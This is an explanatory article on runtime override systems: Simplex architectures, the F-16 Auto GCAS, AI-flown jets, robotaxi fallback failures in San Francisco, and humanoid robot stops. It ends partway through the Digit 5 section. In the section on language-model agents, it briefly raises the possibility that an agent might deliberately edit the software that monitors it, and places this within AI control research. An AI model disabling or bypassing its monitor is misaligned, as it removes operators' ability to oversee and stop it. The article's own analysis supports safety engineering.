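# Whether runtime override systems can keep general-purpose robots and AI agents safe

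## What a runtime override is, and the aircraft system that shows it working

Runtime assurance is a method of keeping a system safe during operation. A monitor watches a controller that nobody has proved safe and overrides it when needed. The controller may be a neural network, an optimisation routine or a human pilot. Engineers use this method when the controller is too complicated to verify and its mistakes cause physical damage. They prove only that a simpler mechanism will take over before harm becomes unavoidable, not that the controller will always behave well.

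The best-known success of runtime assurance is a system on American fighter jets that takes the controls from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It is still unclear whether the method can work as well for driverless cars, humanoids, household robots and software agents. The jet is an easy case in several respects, because everyone agrees what the harm is, a map shows where the ground is, and one manoeuvre nearly always avoids a crash. A household robot carrying a pan of hot oil has no map of the harms it could cause, and stopping suddenly may be the wrong thing for it to do.

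### The Simplex architecture

Much of the field builds on the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. According to *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025), its original purpose was to let engineers safely upgrade a control system while it kept running. An unverified controller, which can be as complex as its builders like, normally runs the system. The fallback is a simple controller that has been proved safe. The monitor reads the system's state and the unverified controller's latest command. Under the switching rule, the command goes through if the fallback could still keep the system safe afterwards; otherwise the fallback takes over.

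The word "afterwards" matters because physical systems have inertia, so a monitor that checked only the next state would usually act too late. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a ground rover whose fallback only brakes as hard as it can. At speed v, with maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which is 4 metres at 4 m/s and 2 m/s². If a wall stands 3 metres ahead, the rover's next position is still harmless, but braking can no longer prevent the crash.

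So the theory needs two sets of states. The failure set contains the states that count as harm, which for the rover means having run into the wall. The safe set contains the states from which some available policy can keep the system out of the failure set from then on. The rover 3 metres from the wall is in neither set, because it hasn't hit the wall but no available policy can keep it from doing so.

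A value function makes the distinction exact. Let ℓ(x) be the signed distance from state x to the failure set, positive outside it and negative inside. Then

V(x) = max over policies of [ min over all future times t of ℓ(x(t)) ],

where x(t) is the state that the system reaches at time t if it starts from x and follows the policy. The inner minimum picks out the worst moment of a given future. The outer maximum picks the policy whose worst moment is least bad. If V(x) is zero or more, some policy avoids failure for good, so the safe set is the set of states with V(x) ≥ 0. For a rover that can only brake, at distance d from the wall, the worst moment comes when it halts, and V = d − v²/(2a). In the example that gives 3 − 4 = −1, although ℓ is still +3. Where wind or other disturbances act on the system, a cautious designer also takes the worst case over those.

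Computing V exactly becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows, so robotics researchers often use a hand-built substitute, the control barrier function. Simplex systems instead use the recoverable region of one particular fallback, which Phan and colleagues define as the largest set of states that contains no failure and that the system never leaves while the fallback is in control. This region lies inside the safe set and can be much smaller. A rover that can steer as well as brake might swerve round a wall 3 metres away, but a monitor built around a braking fallback doesn't take steering into account, so it will brake for obstacles that the unverified controller was about to steer past. Overrides of actions that would have done no harm are called false interventions.

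Verification shrinks the region further. The usual tools overestimate the set of states a system might reach, and the overestimates accumulate over time, so the tools certify fewer states than the fallback can handle. Maderbacher and colleagues address this by attempting new safety proofs while the system runs. When a command would take the system out of the certified region, the fallback takes over as usual, and the software then tries to prove the fallback safe from the state the rejected command would have led to. If the proof succeeds, that state joins the region and the same command is allowed next time. If it fails, the software searches for a short sequence of commands that leads back into the region. Maderbacher and colleagues also criticize many papers on Simplex for assuming a verified fallback and a correct switching rule without showing how to get either, and they point out that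 the guarantee doesn't hold without the proof.

Another limitation of classical Simplex is that the fallback never gives back control. If a rover's fallback is to brake, the first override ends the mission. Neural Simplex, designed by Phan and colleagues, returns control to the learned controller. One test for when to do so is to simulate the learned controller some steps ahead and check that it would not trigger another override. The other is to wait until the system is far enough from the switching boundary. The safety guarantee does not depend on either test, because the ordinary switching rule still applies after the handover.

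While the fallback is in control, the learned controller keeps running in the background and the system retrains it. The training method matters a lot. Phan and colleagues compared two methods on a simulated inverted pendulum, a pole that topples unless the controller keeps correcting it. The first method replaced every dangerous action with the fallback's action and trained the controller on the replacement. The second trained it on the dangerous action itself, with a large penalty attached. After a million training steps, they tested the controllers without the fallback from 1,000 random starting states. Controllers trained with the first method produced a dangerous action in every run, probably because they had never trained on their own errors, while those trained with the second method never produced one. If a filter corrects a controller's actions during training and the controller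 doesn't train on its errors, it can be unfit to run without the filter.

### Black-Box Simplex

The hard part of classical Simplex is proving in advance that the fallback is safe, and there is no direct method for doing this for nonlinear systems. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed this requirement by checking individual plans during operation. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, which are computers that control physical machinery.) The monitor always keeps one already-checked plan in memory, and each cycle runs as follows.

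1. The unverified controller outputs a command for the present moment.
2. A fallback planner, which is also unverified, builds a sequence that begins with that command and continues with a way of reaching safety.
3. The monitor simulates the sequence on a model of the system. It accepts the sequence only if every state along the way is acceptable and would stay acceptable if the last command went on repeating for ever.
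4. An accepted sequence replaces the one in memory. If the monitor rejects the sequence, or cannot finish the check in time, the old one stays.
5. The system carries out the first command of the sequence in memory and removes it, unless it is the only one left. Then the cycle starts again.

Suppose a car has a stored plan to pull over and stop, and its unverified controller issues a command to accelerate. If the planner can find a way to accelerate for one step and then pull over safely, the car accelerates and stores the new plan. If the planner finds nothing or produces nonsense, the car starts to carry out the stored plan. The unverified controller regains control as soon as a later check succeeds.

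The safety proof is a short induction. The car begins with a safe plan in memory. In each cycle, it either replaces that plan with another safe one or executes one step of it, and the rest of a safe plan is still safe. So the system never leaves the acceptable states, whatever the two controllers output.

The theorem assumes that the monitor never accepts an unsafe sequence, which requires an accurate model of the system, a correct reading of its present state and a bound on outside disturbances. It also assumes that the system starts with a safe plan and that plans exist that would keep it safe indefinitely. As examples of such plans, Mehmood and colleagues suggest stopping a car, landing a drone, and flying a group of aeroplanes in circles that do not cross, until a human can step in. The theorem does not guarantee that the system will be useful, since a monitor that rejected every command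 would satisfy it. A second theorem addresses usefulness, but its conditions are demanding for real software. It shows that the unverified controller keeps full control if all its commands are recoverable, the planner always finds a safe sequence where one exists, and the monitor accepts every such sequence.

Both experiments were simulations. In one, twelve robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. The monitor overrode the controller ten times, every robot arrived, and the closest pair came within 1.724 units of each other, just above the minimum allowed distance of 1.7. In the other, F-16s flew straight at one another across a circle. The fallback planner used neural networks compressed from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that was designed for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass 175 feet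 apart, well inside the 500 feet that counts as a near collision. Under Black-Box Simplex, with the limit set at 1,500 feet, the closest distance was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while the monitored version kept the aircraft 1,500.5 feet apart and produced something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed. With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the monitored version interfered much less with the direct routes, keeping the aircraft 1,600 feet apart where the networks alone kept them 5,342 feet apart.

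Those margins are thin because the monitor's model matched the simulated world exactly, so nothing unexpected could happen. Mehmood and colleagues added sensor noise and disturbances to a seven-robot case, where the more careful check took about two milliseconds, but the robots' equations are linear, unlike the aircraft's. Their F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If one processor handles fifteen aircraft in turn, that falls to under four times, and the two seconds between decisions allow roughly seven seconds of look-ahead. The aircraft need almost a minute to reach the centre from the edge of the circle. More processors would help, and a check that overruns only makes the system less useful, because the old plan stays in force.

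### A jet that pulls itself up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has a record in real aircraft as well as in simulation. Lockheed Martin developed it with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot has usually blacked out in a hard turn, lost track of which way is up, or stared at a target for too long. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 26 percent of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. According to AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98 percent of those deaths.

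In Auto GCAS, the pilot is what Simplex calls the unverified controller. According to AFRL, the monitor gets the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and checks a digital map for the terrain around its present and projected positions. It then uses the aircraft's performance to calculate the path a recovery would follow. When that path is about to meet the ground, the fallback rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the normal force of gravity. Classical Simplex lacked a handback, but Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot once the jet is at a safe altitude, Asia Times reports.

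False interventions were a serious concern. Fighter pilots dive at the ground on purpose, and an override that interrupted their attack runs would soon be switched off. The system therefore waits until the last instant to act. In its first save, in 2014, it pulled a jet out of a steep strafing run a split second before impact, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. An earlier trigger would have made that run impossible even for a pilot in full control. Fighter Sweep, a site for military aviators, interviewed current and former F-16 pilots and found none who disliked the system. Pilots would be the first to complain about needless pull-ups, so this is indirect evidence that they are rare, though a count per thousand flying hours would be better.

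Air Combat Command reports 103 test flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups before release, without a failure. That many trials under test conditions cannot rule out a rare fault, but few of the robot systems that borrow the idea have a comparable test record.

By the latest count, the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The figures come from Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm, in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a Russian-language report of 2 December that Israel will fit the system to its own F-16s. Lockheed Martin gives the same numbers alongside plans to field the system in 2019 and 2020, so they are probably some years old and the true total may be higher. The system reached the F-35 in 2019, and Aviation Week (2026) reports that the US Navy will start fitting it to two of its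 jets, the Super Hornet and the Growler.

### How much height the jet needs

A simplified calculation shows what "the last instant" means. Suppose the aircraft is sinking at 100 m/s with its wings already level. It falls 50 metres in the half second between the decision and the start of the pull. A 5 g pull, less 1 g for gravity, gives a net upward acceleration of about 39.24 m/s². Stopping the descent then takes 100²/(2 × 39.24), or about 127 metres, so the aircraft needs about 177 metres in all.

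At 300 metres above flat ground, the margin is 123 metres and the monitor should do nothing. At 177 metres, it has to act. At 150 metres, the jet is still outside the failure set, but this fallback can no longer save it. The margin is the same quantity as V for the rover, except that it is calculated for one fixed manoeuvre rather than the best possible one. If the aircraft could pull harder than 5 g, some states below 177 metres would belong to the true safe set.

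At this rate of descent, every extra tenth of a second of delay means the override must trigger 10 metres higher. Uncertainty also raises the trigger height: if the height reading may be wrong by 20 metres, a careful designer sets the trigger at 197 metres instead of 177. In most of the cases between those two heights, the pilot still has time to act. Better sensing therefore reduces false interventions at the same level of safety.

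Speed matters more than delay because the second term of the formula grows with the square of speed. Fighter Sweep reports that when a student pilot was rescued, his jet began its recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, or about 2,670 metres and 335 m/s. That altitude may be measured from sea level rather than from the desert floor. If all of the speed had been downward, the simple formula would give a required height of about 1,600 metres. The real requirement is larger because an aircraft in a steep dive has to roll upright first, and its wings then bend the flight path forward before they do much to slow the descent. A real monitor has to predict these movements from a proper model of the aircraft.

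### The same idea with an AI at the controls

Auto GCAS treats the pilot as a controller that nobody has proved safe, so one might expect a similar system to guard AI pilots. The US Air Force tests autonomous flight on the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that in May 2024 the X-62A carried Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, at more than 550 miles an hour with AI in control. In April 2026 an AI agent flew the aircraft through 27 interceptions of another jet, using live data from an infrared sensor.

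A parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, dealt with overrides directly. Engineers installed an outside developer's autonomous agent on the aircraft and evaluated safety rules meant to keep it within limits the operators had set (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). Ryan does not describe what happens when the agent reaches a limit, or say that the rules are Auto GCAS. The tests show that the Air Force wants this kind of safeguard for AI pilots, but they do not yet show how well it works.

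A second group of AI-flown F-16s, in a programme called VENOM, has a pilot on board as one visible safeguard. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, describes a switch that lets the pilot move between human and AI control. This is sensible for a test programme, but nobody can verify a human fallback in the Simplex sense, and an aircraft flying at 100 m/s travels 100 metres for every second the pilot hesitates. Pilots also sometimes fail to react at all, which is why Auto GCAS exists.

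### Five conditions

The aircraft case works for reasons that one can state separately, and each is a condition to put to any other system.

1. Somebody can write the harm down as a set of states. For Auto GCAS it is every position at or below the surface of the terrain. Without a failure set there is nothing to measure a distance from, and V has no meaning.
2. Sensors can establish where the system is in relation to that set. The F-16 has satellite navigation and a map. The map covers terrain only, and Lockheed Martin developed a separate system for collisions with other aircraft.
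3. A model can predict the consequences of actions, with errors small enough to allow for. Engineers know very well how an F-16 responds to a 5 g pull. In Black-Box Simplex almost the whole guarantee rests on this condition and the previous one.
4. A fallback exists, and somebody has verified it. Classical Simplex does this once, in advance; Black-Box Simplex does it afresh for each plan. Either way there must be some manoeuvre that leads to lasting safety.
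5. The override comes in time, and the controller cannot bypass it.

The fifth condition is the one Auto GCAS meets only in part. It meets the timing requirement, but the pilot can switch the recovery off. The designers could accept this because a pilot has good reason to want the system to succeed and may know something that isn't on the map. Neither reason automatically applies to a learned controller, so giving it the same switch would need another justification.

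A system can meet all five conditions and still be useless, like a car that stays safe by never leaving its parking space. So for each case we also need to ask how often the override interrupts work that would have gone well. The second theorem of Mehmood and colleagues addresses this question.

### What foundation models change

Foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then use for many tasks, are now entering robots and vehicles. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) sets out an agenda for assuring such machines, with Simplex as the last line of defence. It argues that nobody can verify a model this large and open-ended as a whole, so engineers should separate its capability from its authority. The model may produce the high-performance behaviour, but it can act on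 the world only while a monitor confirms that the safety conditions are met. Otherwise, a verified controller brakes, hovers or aborts.

The monitor needs a description of the situation that its rules can refer to. Zheng and colleagues propose symbolic world models, explicit descriptions of objects, their properties and their relations, which neural networks would extract from camera images and other sensor data. A rule such as "keep two metres from pedestrians" can then refer to an entry in a list instead of a pattern of pixels. But if the neural network records a pedestrian as a signpost, the entry has the right format and every later step of reasoning from it is wrong. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and want the description to include uncertainty and to mark things as "unknown" where appropriate. That helps when the network's uncertainty estimates are good, but it does little about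 confident mistakes. The second condition, which a GPS receiver and a map met for the F-16, is therefore one of the hardest to meet here.

The agenda also describes limits on monitors. Some properties that engineers can prove on paper cannot be monitored during operation, because they depend on hidden physical states or future behaviour, or because the check takes too long. Some thresholds, such as how uncertain perception may be before the fallback takes over, have to come from testing. Zheng and colleagues stress that these thresholds are empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee. A runtime override for this kind of robot will therefore rely on both proofs and measurements, and its overall reliability depends on the measurements.

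Vision-language-action policies, the foundation models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements, make the first and fourth conditions harder to meet as well. Their appeal is that one policy can do many jobs, but each job brings its own kinds of harm. Geometry is enough to define hitting a table, but not pouring water onto a power strip or handing a knife to a toddler. The safe response also varies by job. Freezing is usually fine for an arm holding nothing, but an arm holding a full kettle over somebody's lap should not simply let go or cut its motors.

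Language-model agents act over many steps by calling software tools. The state to be monitored consists of files, accounts and messages, some of them on machines that the monitor cannot read. No equation of motion predicts how deleting a database will affect a business. Sometimes a fallback exists, such as restoring a backup, but an email cannot be recalled once somebody has read it. The second half of the fifth condition also becomes a practical concern. A fighter jet's autopilot cannot edit the software that overrides it, but an agent with permission to run commands on the computer that hosts its monitor may be able to. If the agent might do so deliberately, the problem belongs to the field of AI control, where a weaker trusted model typically monitors a stronger untrusted one.

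## Driverless cars: a fallback that depends on understanding the scene

The F-16's override has one manoeuvre, and the pilot takes over again afterwards. A driverless car has several possible manoeuvres and no driver, so its software has to identify which one suits the street it is on. This went wrong in San Francisco in 2023, when a car moved instead of staying still, and again in 2025, when many cars failed to move when they should have.

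### The minimal risk condition

When a driverless car cannot continue its trip, it is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition. The term comes from SAE J3016, the industry document that sorts automated driving into levels. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite its name, the term means only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest level available.

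A car can come to a safe stop in several ways. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, ranked them by how much of the car still worked. A car with a moderate fault pulled over. If it had lost part of its main driving system, it slowed gradually and avoided places such as intersections. If it had lost all of that system, it braked quickly in its lane. It then parked, switched on its hazard lights and waited for staff to collect it.

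If a car only has trouble interpreting a situation, it can also stop and contact a remote operator. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that driverless cars generally work this way.

None of these fallbacks is safe everywhere. Stopping in the lane is fine on a quiet street but dangerous on a fast road. Pulling over clears the lane, but the car has to drive further, so it needs to know what is beside, in front of and underneath it. Asking a human takes time, and the car has to do something while it waits. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, has argued for years that J3016 should set a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition. In his view, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not is arguably only level 3, which requires a person ready to take over. Robotaxi companies describe their cars as level 4, which needs no such person.

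### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

The most detailed public account of a fallback causing harm comes from Cruise (2024), which released a law firm's investigation and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman used both to rebuild the timeline, but warns that they probably present the company as favorably as possible and that the technical analysis is heavily redacted.

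A pedestrian crossing 5th Street at night against the signal had stopped in the lane next to the Cruise car's. Times in the table start from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet short of the point of impact |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car, at 19.1 mph, sends its first braking and steering commands |
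| 0 s | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It stops |
| 1.83 s | It sets off again in order to pull over |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) |

Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the first impact was avoidable. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely only if it had started to brake by the moment she landed, 0.78 seconds before the impact. In the terms used for the rover, the car was then at the edge of the region from which braking could still prevent a collision. Exponent concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman replies that an immediate response was physically possible. He also thinks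 the danger was visible earlier, because the car was tracking both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and their predicted paths crossed. The software checked whether either of them would enter the car's path but did not check whether they might hit each other.

What happened after the stop is much less disputed. According to Exponent, an alert driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without looking.

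The car drove on because of two errors. The software's response depended on which side of the car had been hit. It determined this from the tracking data just before impact, when the lidar (the laser sensors that measure distance) detected only the pedestrian's raised leg. The tracking data wrongly placed her beside the car, so the software recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a move to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane and should have been able to stay there, but its map had the edge of the lane labelled wrongly. If the software had identified the impact correctly, or the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

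Cruise's software had the wrong location for the pedestrian. Exponent rules out a failure to recognise her as a person as a cause of the second movement. After a collision, the software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian.

Of the five conditions that the aircraft system largely meets, the Cruise car most clearly failed the one about sensing. The F-16 needs its position and a map of fixed terrain, whereas the car had to locate a person in a spot its own bodywork hid from the lidar, a second after a violent and unfamiliar event. A side camera showed her legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them.

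The condition about prediction therefore failed, because a model that places the pedestrian beside the car will predict that pulling over is harmless. More checking of the same kind would not have helped. A Black-Box Simplex monitor approves a plan only after simulating it, but it would have approved this one if the simulation had started with the pedestrian in the same wrong position.

The car had reached a suitable fallback at 1.78 seconds, but the software then switched to a worse one. The jet has only one manoeuvre, so most of the work is verifying it. Cruise could have verified both of its manoeuvres and still had this accident, because the error was in choosing between them.

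The timing condition failed because the car acted too quickly for humans to veto its response. It set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping. The operators who might have intervened connected within about five seconds, when the car was already pulling over. One of them had seen the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and heard the bumps. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for the operators.

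A much cruder monitor cut the dragging short. The trapped pedestrian held back one of the wheels, and the software detected that the wheels were turning at different rates and stopped the car as if it had a mechanical fault. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet. The wheel sensors helped because they required no understanding of the scene, but they took about four seconds of movement to trigger the stop and were meant to detect a different problem.

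Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 copies of the software and describes an update that would have kept the car stationary. Cruise later ceased operations, and NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, closed its investigation in January 2025 (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

One lesson from the Cruise case is that a car should stay stopped and request human help when its software is uncertain. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had built its cars to do roughly that at traffic lights that had lost power.

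On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator in a filing that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases the car first asks a remote operator to confirm that it is safe to go and waits for the answer, which normally comes promptly. Waymo's first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

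This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the number of requests rose far above the usual level and the answers slowed down, leaving some cars standing at intersections. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without outside help. Some reports misread this as more than 1,500 stalled cars. In more than 96 percent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the figures don't give a failure rate per dark signal.

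The trouble arrived suddenly because a backlog starts to grow once requests come in faster than operators can answer them. In an invented example, 20 operators who each need a minute per request can answer 20 a minute. Cars hardly wait if 15 requests arrive every minute, but if 25 arrive, the backlog grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting and the newest faces a delay of 15 minutes, even though no individual car or operator has changed. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says the company declined at a hearing in March 2026 to give the ratio of operators to cars.

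A small staff can usually serve a large fleet because cars need help at different times and for unrelated reasons, but in a power cut they all need help at once. The backlog can also grow because a waiting car blocks the car behind it. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in the pictures from that night, and he suspects that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests can make delays worse than a staff shortage alone would. Before Waymo had given an explanation, he also raised the possibility that the cars could not reach the operators at all, which would be a worse problem. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals.

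### A stop that is safe for one car

Considered alone, each waiting car was in a reasonable state because it was stationary, visible and unlikely to hit anybody. But the city's emergency services had to worry about a different harm, a blocked road.

The failure set for a fleet includes combinations of individual car states that are harmless separately. On a street with two lanes in one direction, one stopped car leaves a lane open, but two stopped side by side block the street. A monitor that checks each car against its own safe set will pass both. To catch this, someone has to define a failure set for the whole fleet, such as every state in which a street on an ambulance route is fully blocked, and monitor all the cars together.

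SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed together with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, reports that a stopped Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Others got in the way of crews at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. One public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One of them stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The agency counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It thinks the true number was higher because its staff had more urgent things to do than file reports. It also says that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

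Suspending the service was a fallback for the whole fleet, with Waymo's managers as the monitor. They suspended it almost an hour after the surge began, and the suspension couldn't take effect at once because cars heading for a depot or a parking space still had to get through the dark intersections. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension. Koopman told Fortune that this looked like a failure of operational management and not of the software in the cars. That seems right but incomplete, because the software was designed on the assumption that an operator would be free, which made the number of operators on duty part of the safety case.

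Waymo made two main changes. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals now triggers an internal alert, so staff can react sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and cuts the number of requests. The second change returns some authority to the unverified controller. That may well be justified, because the cars had crossed many dark signals without trouble, and a needless request is a false intervention that does more harm the longer the queue is. Judging the change properly would require knowing how often operators had told a car not to go.

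A label for power cuts does not help in other emergencies, and at least two occurred in 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes dozens of Waymo cars stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, some of which ran out of power and had to be towed. Human drivers were presumably stuck in that traffic too, so only part of this counts against the cars. The second case is more like the power cut. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that in November several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, and Waymo paused its service in the city. By August the company was operating in 15 American cities, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that its cars keep encountering situations for which they have no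 scripted response.

The two San Francisco failures also call for opposite design changes. Koopman suspects that Cruise made its cars so quick to pull over partly because it had drawn heavy criticism for blocking traffic. He proposes that cars wait briefly for a remote operator after any collision, which is sensible for an isolated crash. But after an earthquake that caused many collisions at once and took down the phone network, this rule would leave cars stopped all over the city, some of them blocking ambulances.

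### What crash rates can show

Robotaxi companies can reasonably reply that their cars hurt fewer people. At the March 2026 hearing, Waymo's Michael Magee told the city's supervisors that in San Francisco its cars have 88 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers do. In its account of the power cut, the company cites more than 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving across all its cities.

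The comparison is Waymo's own and depends on how it matched the human drivers, but it would be hard to attribute such a large difference to the method alone. The result is evidence about the whole system, including the learned driver, the fallbacks, the remote operators and the company's choice of where and when to run. The whole system's performance is the right thing to measure when deciding whether to allow robotaxis at all. Delayed ambulances matter too, but it would take many to cancel out a reduction of this size.

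The same figure is a poor measure of the fallback. If the learned driver rarely gets into trouble, the fallback is rarely needed, and even a bad one will barely affect the total. Cruise estimated that its collision software could cause a crash with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and it had driven a little over five million miles when the accident happened. If such crashes occur at random at that rate, a fleet has between a 61 and a 95 percent chance of driving five million miles without one. Cruise's overall driving record could not have revealed this fault, but Koopman reports that its chief executive cited that record to defend keeping the fleet on the road after the accident.

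Driving more miles does help reveal rare faults. A fault like Cruise's should appear between one and ten times in 100 million miles. But to be 95 percent confident that a fault occurs less than once per 100 million miles, a company needs to drive about 300 million miles without seeing it, and strictly speaking the count restarts whenever an update changes the relevant software. Crash statistics would not include the power cut at any mileage, because a car standing still in front of an ambulance doesn't count as a crash.

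A fallback should be evaluated over all the times it took over, by measuring how often it made things worse, how long the car stayed where it stopped, and what it was blocking. Waymo has some of this data, since California requires it to report stops of two minutes or more. It voluntarily released the total for the power cut but still claims confidentiality for its regular reports. At the hearing, it declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. San Francisco has asked the state regulator to make the number, duration and location of such stops public.

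## A humanoid in a warehouse: stopping a robot that falls when switched off

A stopped car may block an ambulance, but it stays upright without help from its software, whereas a two-legged robot falls over when its motors lose power. Factories have long relied on cutting power as the fallback for almost every fault, but that doesn't work for a humanoid.

An ordinary industrial robot arm is bolted to the floor, and springs clamp brakes onto its joints when the power is cut. The arm stops quickly and holds its position, so cutting the power puts it in a safe state without relying on any sensor or computer. Engineers can therefore use the same power cutoff to respond to an open gate, a broken cable or a crashed computer.

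A standing humanoid, like the inverted pendulum in the Neural Simplex experiments, needs constant correction to stay upright. Locking the joints doesn't help much, because a robot that freezes in mid-stride topples. So the fallback has to be a movement, which requires working motors, sensors and balance software.

The energy of a fall is the robot's mass times gravity times the height its centre of mass drops. For a 70 kg robot with its centre of mass at 0.9 metres, that is 70 × 9.81 × 0.9, or about 620 joules. Agility Robotics' newest humanoid, Digit 5, is nearly six feet tall and weighs 284 pounds (129 kg), according to *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026). If its centre of mass is also at 0.9 metres, its fall would release about 1,140 joules. A full 50-pound load held one metre up would add about 220 joules.

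If a falling robot topples like a uniform pole 1.8 metres long, it can also hit anyone within 1.8 metres, and its head reaches the floor at about 7.3 m/s. Starting from a lean of five degrees, the fall takes about 1.3 seconds, which is enough time for an alert person to step back but not for someone looking the other way.

### The stop functions of earlier Digits

According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, Digit's only safety function by the third build was a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell whenever communication with the controller failed. Cutting power when a signal is lost is good practice for a bolted-down arm, but on Digit it caused the kind of accident the controller was supposed to prevent.

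The next version carried its own safety computer, which could step in if the main control system had a bug or made a bad decision. This is close to the Simplex arrangement. The robot also gained a category 1 stop, in which, as Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) explains, the motors keep their power while the machine slows down and lose it only afterwards. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. Digit now also made a category 1 stop when it lost communication. A biped has to end the controlled part of the stop in a posture it can hold without power, or it will fall when the power is cut.

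Automation World reports that the safety computer's functions met performance level d, a grade in the machine-safety standard ISO 13849. At that level, a safety function may fail dangerously, meaning that it would not work when needed, between once in a million hours and once in ten million. A fleet of 500 robots working 20 hours a day runs for 3.65 million hours a year, so its owner should expect between 0.4 and 3.7 such failures annually. A failure hurts somebody only if they need the safety function before the staff or the robot's own diagnostics find the fault.

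Operating experience cannot confirm a grade like this. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours in customers' facilities. Even if no safety function had failed in that time, one could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that failures occur less than once in about 22,000 hours. The grade is based on engineers' analysis of the components, as it is for most industrial machines.

None of this was enough to let people approach the robot. Every Digit that Agility had deployed by mid-2026 worked behind physical barriers when its movement or balance could endanger staff. Agility Robotics' *The Latest From Agility* reports that a laboratory recognized by OSHA, the American workplace-safety regulator, inspected Digit at an online retailer's fulfilment site in 2025 and passed it. The inspection supports using Digit in a fenced-off cell, but provides no evidence about using it beside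 people.

### Digit 5 and its seated fallback

Agility unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 as a robot that can work near people without barriers. Daniel Diez, the company's chief business officer, gives the commercial reason in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), saying that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass enclosure.

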